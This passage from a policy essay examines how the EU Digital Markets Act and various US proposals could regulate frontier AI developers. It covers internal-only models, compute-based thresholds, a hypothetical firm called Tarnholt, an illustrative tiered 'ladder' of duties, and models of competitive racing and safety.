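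Fixed duties let a regulator act without arguing over harm, but legislators have to know in advance which conduct to forbid. The DMA's legislators could draw on years of complaints about app stores. They anticipated the problems of cloud computing less well, and the DMA's interoperability duty does not cover cloud services. A detailed list for AI would probably become outdated even faster. A broad duty followed by a specification decision looks more promising, since the Commission finished both rounds of those decisions within six months.

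Escalating penalties according to a firm's conduct is fair to firms, because they can avoid every penalty by complying. But it does nothing about the growth of a firm that complies, and the DMA's fines so far are a weak deterrent to violations. An AI regime could retain escalating penalties for violations and also tie a firm's duties to measures of its power.

A forced sale is expensive and hard to reverse, which is a good reason to leave structural remedies until last. But the DMA's route to a forced sale takes at least two years and is untested. A break-up would also work differently for AI. Google would lose its flight search service by selling it, but an AI developer that split in two could leave each half with a copy of the same model. A regulator would have to divide the chips, staff and contracts instead. A temporary limit on acquisitions would be easier to undo, so it could come earlier.

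### Power without customers

User thresholds work badly for AI models that a company uses only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be sold safely. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility also covers its own use of models.

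A company that held back its best model would look less powerful under the DMA than one that released it. The unreleased model would add no end users or business users, however much it helped the company with research or financial trading.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to automate AI research, which could help the leading firm extend its lead. They warn that, without outsiders noticing, a firm might accumulate enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions. This scenario is hypothetical, but user numbers would not reveal it in advance.

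Laws written specifically for AI have trouble with internal use too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU's AI Act with laws in California and New York and a US federal bill:

| Law or bill | How it treats internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use | This reading is untested, and detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
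| California's SB 53 | Large developers send officials a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter | No definition of "extensive" internal use, and no independent check of the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries, plus registration every two years | The register lists developers but not their internal models |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Officials can request code, training data and model weights | The ban on deploying without complying applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody |

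Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. A regulator often needs information about a system to establish that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until it has established this. The DMA mostly avoids the problem because outsiders can estimate an app's audience. For internal models, the first trigger would have to be something else outsiders can see, such as spending or electricity use, and the first duty would be to disclose the models.

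### Slow tests, political power and foreign firms

The DMA's three-year test of durability keeps ChatGPT search outside the presumption until at least the end of 2027. AI could advance a long way in that time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with the second half of that progress coming in the last three months. The scenario may prove far too fast, but if it were right, a company could not meet a three-year test until long after the change was over, and a 12-month investigation that began halfway through would also finish too late.

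A shorter test would catch more firms whose lead was temporary. That is tolerable if the first duties are light and firms can easily leave the list.

Contestability is a narrower aim than limiting power. Three AI developers could compete fiercely for customers while one of them ran most of a country's cyber defences. The market would be contestable, but the government would still depend on a single supplier. The DMA imposes no duties concerning military contracts or lobbying, which procurement and lobbying rules are better suited to address. A gatekeeper regime could still help by showing officials who controls the most capable models and the chips that run them.

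The EU's reach is another limit. It can dictate what a firm does in the European market and base fines on worldwide turnover, but it cannot directly stop a training run in Texas. The US government has much more power over American developers. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

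*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reported the end of the controls on Fable in early July. It also reported that OpenAI wanted the US government to take a 5% stake in the company. A government with a stake in an AI company would have a financial reason to object if the EU restrained that company.

The EU could still regulate foreign models through the companies that offer them locally. Thomas proposes a US version, in which cloud hosts and resellers could provide a foreign model only after it had passed American tests. This approach covers models sold to businesses reasonably well, but not a model that a foreign developer uses only in its own country.

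### Proposals to regulate AI developers as firms

Some European proposals would put AI developers directly under the DMA. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) argued for making certain AI software a core platform service and treating certain developers as gatekeepers. Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025) called for a category for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, and for giving outside firms access to gatekeepers' training data. The Open Markets Institute's European branch wants the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately and investigate whether foundation models need a category. It also proposes rules against restricting access to models and against imposing discriminatory terms on developers who build on them.

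ICLE opposes an AI category because AI is "not a single, unitary technology or service". This objection is strong against a category for AI as a whole but weaker against one for foundation models, which companies sell to developers in broadly similar ways. A new category would still miss models that companies use only internally, unless legislators also replaced the user thresholds.

Several American proposals start from the developer instead of the service. The table shows three of them.

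| Proposal | Who is covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025 | A firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research in the past year, or plans to this year | Left open, from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A developer of models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Safety tests, independent evaluation and risk reports every six months |
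| Thomas, 2026 | A firm with a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, plus case-by-case designation of firms that evade the rule | Compulsory membership in an industry body that tests models, including internal ones |

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory. AI developers also keep changing their models, and some risks, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a training method, aren't tied to any particular model. Rules for the whole firm can cover all of this without anyone having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

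Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to the $1 billion spending threshold. The first is that a firm could stay below it by splitting its spending among several companies. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a split would be obvious. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, small firms could do great harm without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, although they expect the largest developers to need special rules anyway. The second objection matters less for power concentration, because harm from many small firms is a different problem from power held by a few.

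Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) comes closest to the DMA's method of escalation. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. One option would let an agency stop a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To limit political abuse, the framework would either confine the agency to specified violations or require it to go to court first. Risk reports under the framework would cover internal models if they were substantially riskier than the public ones. Anthropic is proposing rules for itself and its competitors, so legislators have reason to check which developers its thresholds leave out. The framework aims to prevent catastrophes, so it would not limit the growth of a developer that passed every safety test.

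OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should make the rules. OpenAI's framework would write several state laws into federal law and bar the states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework.

Thomas models the industry body on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. To keep AI companies from writing rules to suit themselves, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and have the government supervisor set the membership threshold. The supervisor could also write a rule itself if the industry failed to produce an adequate one. These safeguards are sensible, but a supervisor that relied on the industry's experts might struggle to tell whether a rule was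 adequate.

Analysts disagree over what to measure. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on the computing power used in pretraining, the first stage of training, become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models. The Center for Data Innovation wants a US government body to define frontier models by their capabilities and keep the definition current. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a capability trigger would reward developers for not testing for dangerous abilities, since they could then avoid regulation. Their argument is persuasive for the first trigger, but a firm has much less chance to avoid discovering such abilities once it is under the regime and outside evaluators can test its models.

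### A developer with few customers

Tarnholt is a hypothetical American AI developer. At the end of 2026, investors value it at €240 billion, although its turnover is €900 million, of which €90 million comes from the EU. It sells access to an older model to 30 companies, eight of them in the EU, while only its own researchers use its strongest model. It spends €9 billion a year on AI research and controls 12% of the world's AI computing power.

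| Part of the DMA | Result for Tarnholt |
|---|---|
| Turnover or market value | Passes on market value |
| The same core platform service in three member states | Probably fails, because selling access to a model does not clearly fit any of the ten categories |
| 45 million end users and 10,000 business users | Fails |
| Three years above those user numbers | Fails |
| Designation without the numbers | Very unlikely, because few businesses reach customers through its service |
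| The lighter tier for future gatekeepers | Very unlikely, for the same reason |

Tarnholt therefore has no duties under the DMA and does not have to tell the Commission when it buys a rival. This is the right result in the DMA's own terms, because Tarnholt controls very few European firms' access to their customers. Its power comes from chips and research, which the thresholds do not measure.

Even if the Commission could designate Tarnholt, turnover would be a poor basis for fining it, because the firm depends mainly on investors' money. The DMA's ceiling of 10% of worldwide turnover would be €90 million, or 1% of Tarnholt's research budget.

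### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an illustration, not a proposal from any source. The Level 1 amount is based on Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, and the other figures are invented. A firm at a higher level also has the duties of the levels below it.

| | Level 1: disclosure | Level 2: inspection | Level 3: limits on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The firm spends more than €1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | It also controls at least 5% of the world's AI computing power | It controls at least 15%, and its best internal model is clearly ahead of anything its rivals sell |
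| Duty | Register, and report its computing power and strongest models every six months, including internal ones | Let independent evaluators test internal models, and give notice of acquisitions and mass hiring from rivals | Get approval before buying AI firms or adding computing power |
| Rebuttal | Within 30 days, the firm can show that the money went elsewhere | Within 60 days, it can show that others control the chips | The regulator has to prove both conditions at a hearing before the duty starts |
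| Way down | One year below the amount | Six months below 5% | The status ends after a year unless the regulator proves the conditions again |

Tarnholt would be at Level 2. Evaluators would test its internal model, but Tarnholt could keep buying chips without permission. If its share rose to 16% and the evaluators found its model far ahead of its rivals' products, the regulator could open a Level 3 case.

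Tarnholt could also move down by giving up some of the power that put it in Level 2. If it leased two thirds of its chips to independent developers on long contracts, it would control only 4% of the world's computing power and would leave Level 2 after six months. Meta, by contrast, got Facebook Marketplace off the DMA's list by making it less useful to businesses. The regulator would need a rule on common control to stop Tarnholt from leasing the chips to a company it secretly ran.

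The burden of proof shifts from the firm to the regulator as the duties become heavier. A mistaken presumption at Level 1 only creates some paperwork for a firm, so the firm can reasonably bear the burden. At Level 3 the regulator has to prove its case, because a mistake could stop the firm's growth. Each level also produces the information needed for the next, which partly solves Kwon and Casper's circular problem. Breaches at any level would be punished separately, with fines that rise for repeated breaches. If a firm's turnover was low, officials could base its fines on research spending instead.

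The ladder has serious weaknesses. Estimates of the world's AI computing power are uncertain, and a firm just below 5% would dispute them. Evaluators would have to judge whether a model is "clearly ahead" while under heavy pressure. The ladder also omits lobbying and military contracts.

The EU would struggle to enforce the ladder alone. Tarnholt earns a tenth of its turnover in Europe and might leave the market rather than open its best model to inspectors. The ladder would work much better if the United States adopted it, or at least recognised the same evaluators.

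### Would more rivals weaken safety?

EU legislators wrote the DMA to help rivals challenge the leading firms, but in frontier AI, more rivals could make development less safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have modelled firms racing to build AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. They start from the assumption that whatever a firm spends on speed, it cannot spend on safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them so that they have room for both speed and safety, which is almost the opposite of the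 DMA's aim of contestability.

In Gan's model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, but the other labs bear part of the added risk of catastrophe. Gan measures the pressure to race by how much another month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period and is not itself a probability. In the baseline, the required reduction is 0.083, and the contest for the prize accounts for about 91% of it.

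| Gan's baseline | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The labs race | 75% |
| The labs race, but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% |
| One common rule sets the labs' research share | 4.1% |

The labs race through the critical period in 18 months, and a common rule extends it to 69 months. The 75% comes from a scenario, so the table illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast. Gan also tests a starting risk of 25%, and the race remains a major cause of the added risk. Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided the industry's total risk at a given research share stays the same.

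One reply is that competition affects different parts of the industry differently. Tsoy (2026) models a language model provider and several competing firms that build products on its model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Many of the DMA's duties help firms that build apps and services, where the race objection is weaker. But the two parts overlap. If OpenAI obtains Google's search data under the July 2026 decision, it will become a stronger rival in frontier AI as well as in search.

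The Civitas Institute argues that competition makes products safer, citing the American car industry under three dominant firms. It also argues that a few large companies can capture their regulator more easily. The risk of capture is a good reason not to protect a few AI developers from competition. The comparison with cars is less convincing, because drivers have a personal interest in buying safe ones. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, many AI harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so market pressure does less to prevent them.

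The access a regime gives rivals may matter more than their number. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real sharing is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals. Still, the result suggests that subsidizing a fourth frontier lab would intensify the race, while a duty to share research could ease it. Sharing can spread dangerous abilities, so a regulator would have to exclude some findings.

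Rivals could also compete for customers while cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that even an unfounded fear of competition law can deter them from cooperating. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that American policymakers already have the tools to remove that fear. But Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause. Thomas would write an exception for safety coordination into law.

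A binding public rule avoids much of this difficulty because it requires no agreement among the companies. A voluntary accord is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

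Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. This is a problem for the illustrative ladder, because Level 3 would restrict only the leader. It could reduce Tarnholt's lead while the firms behind it kept racing. To slow the race, lawmakers would need a separate limit on speed for every developer near the frontier, whatever its level.
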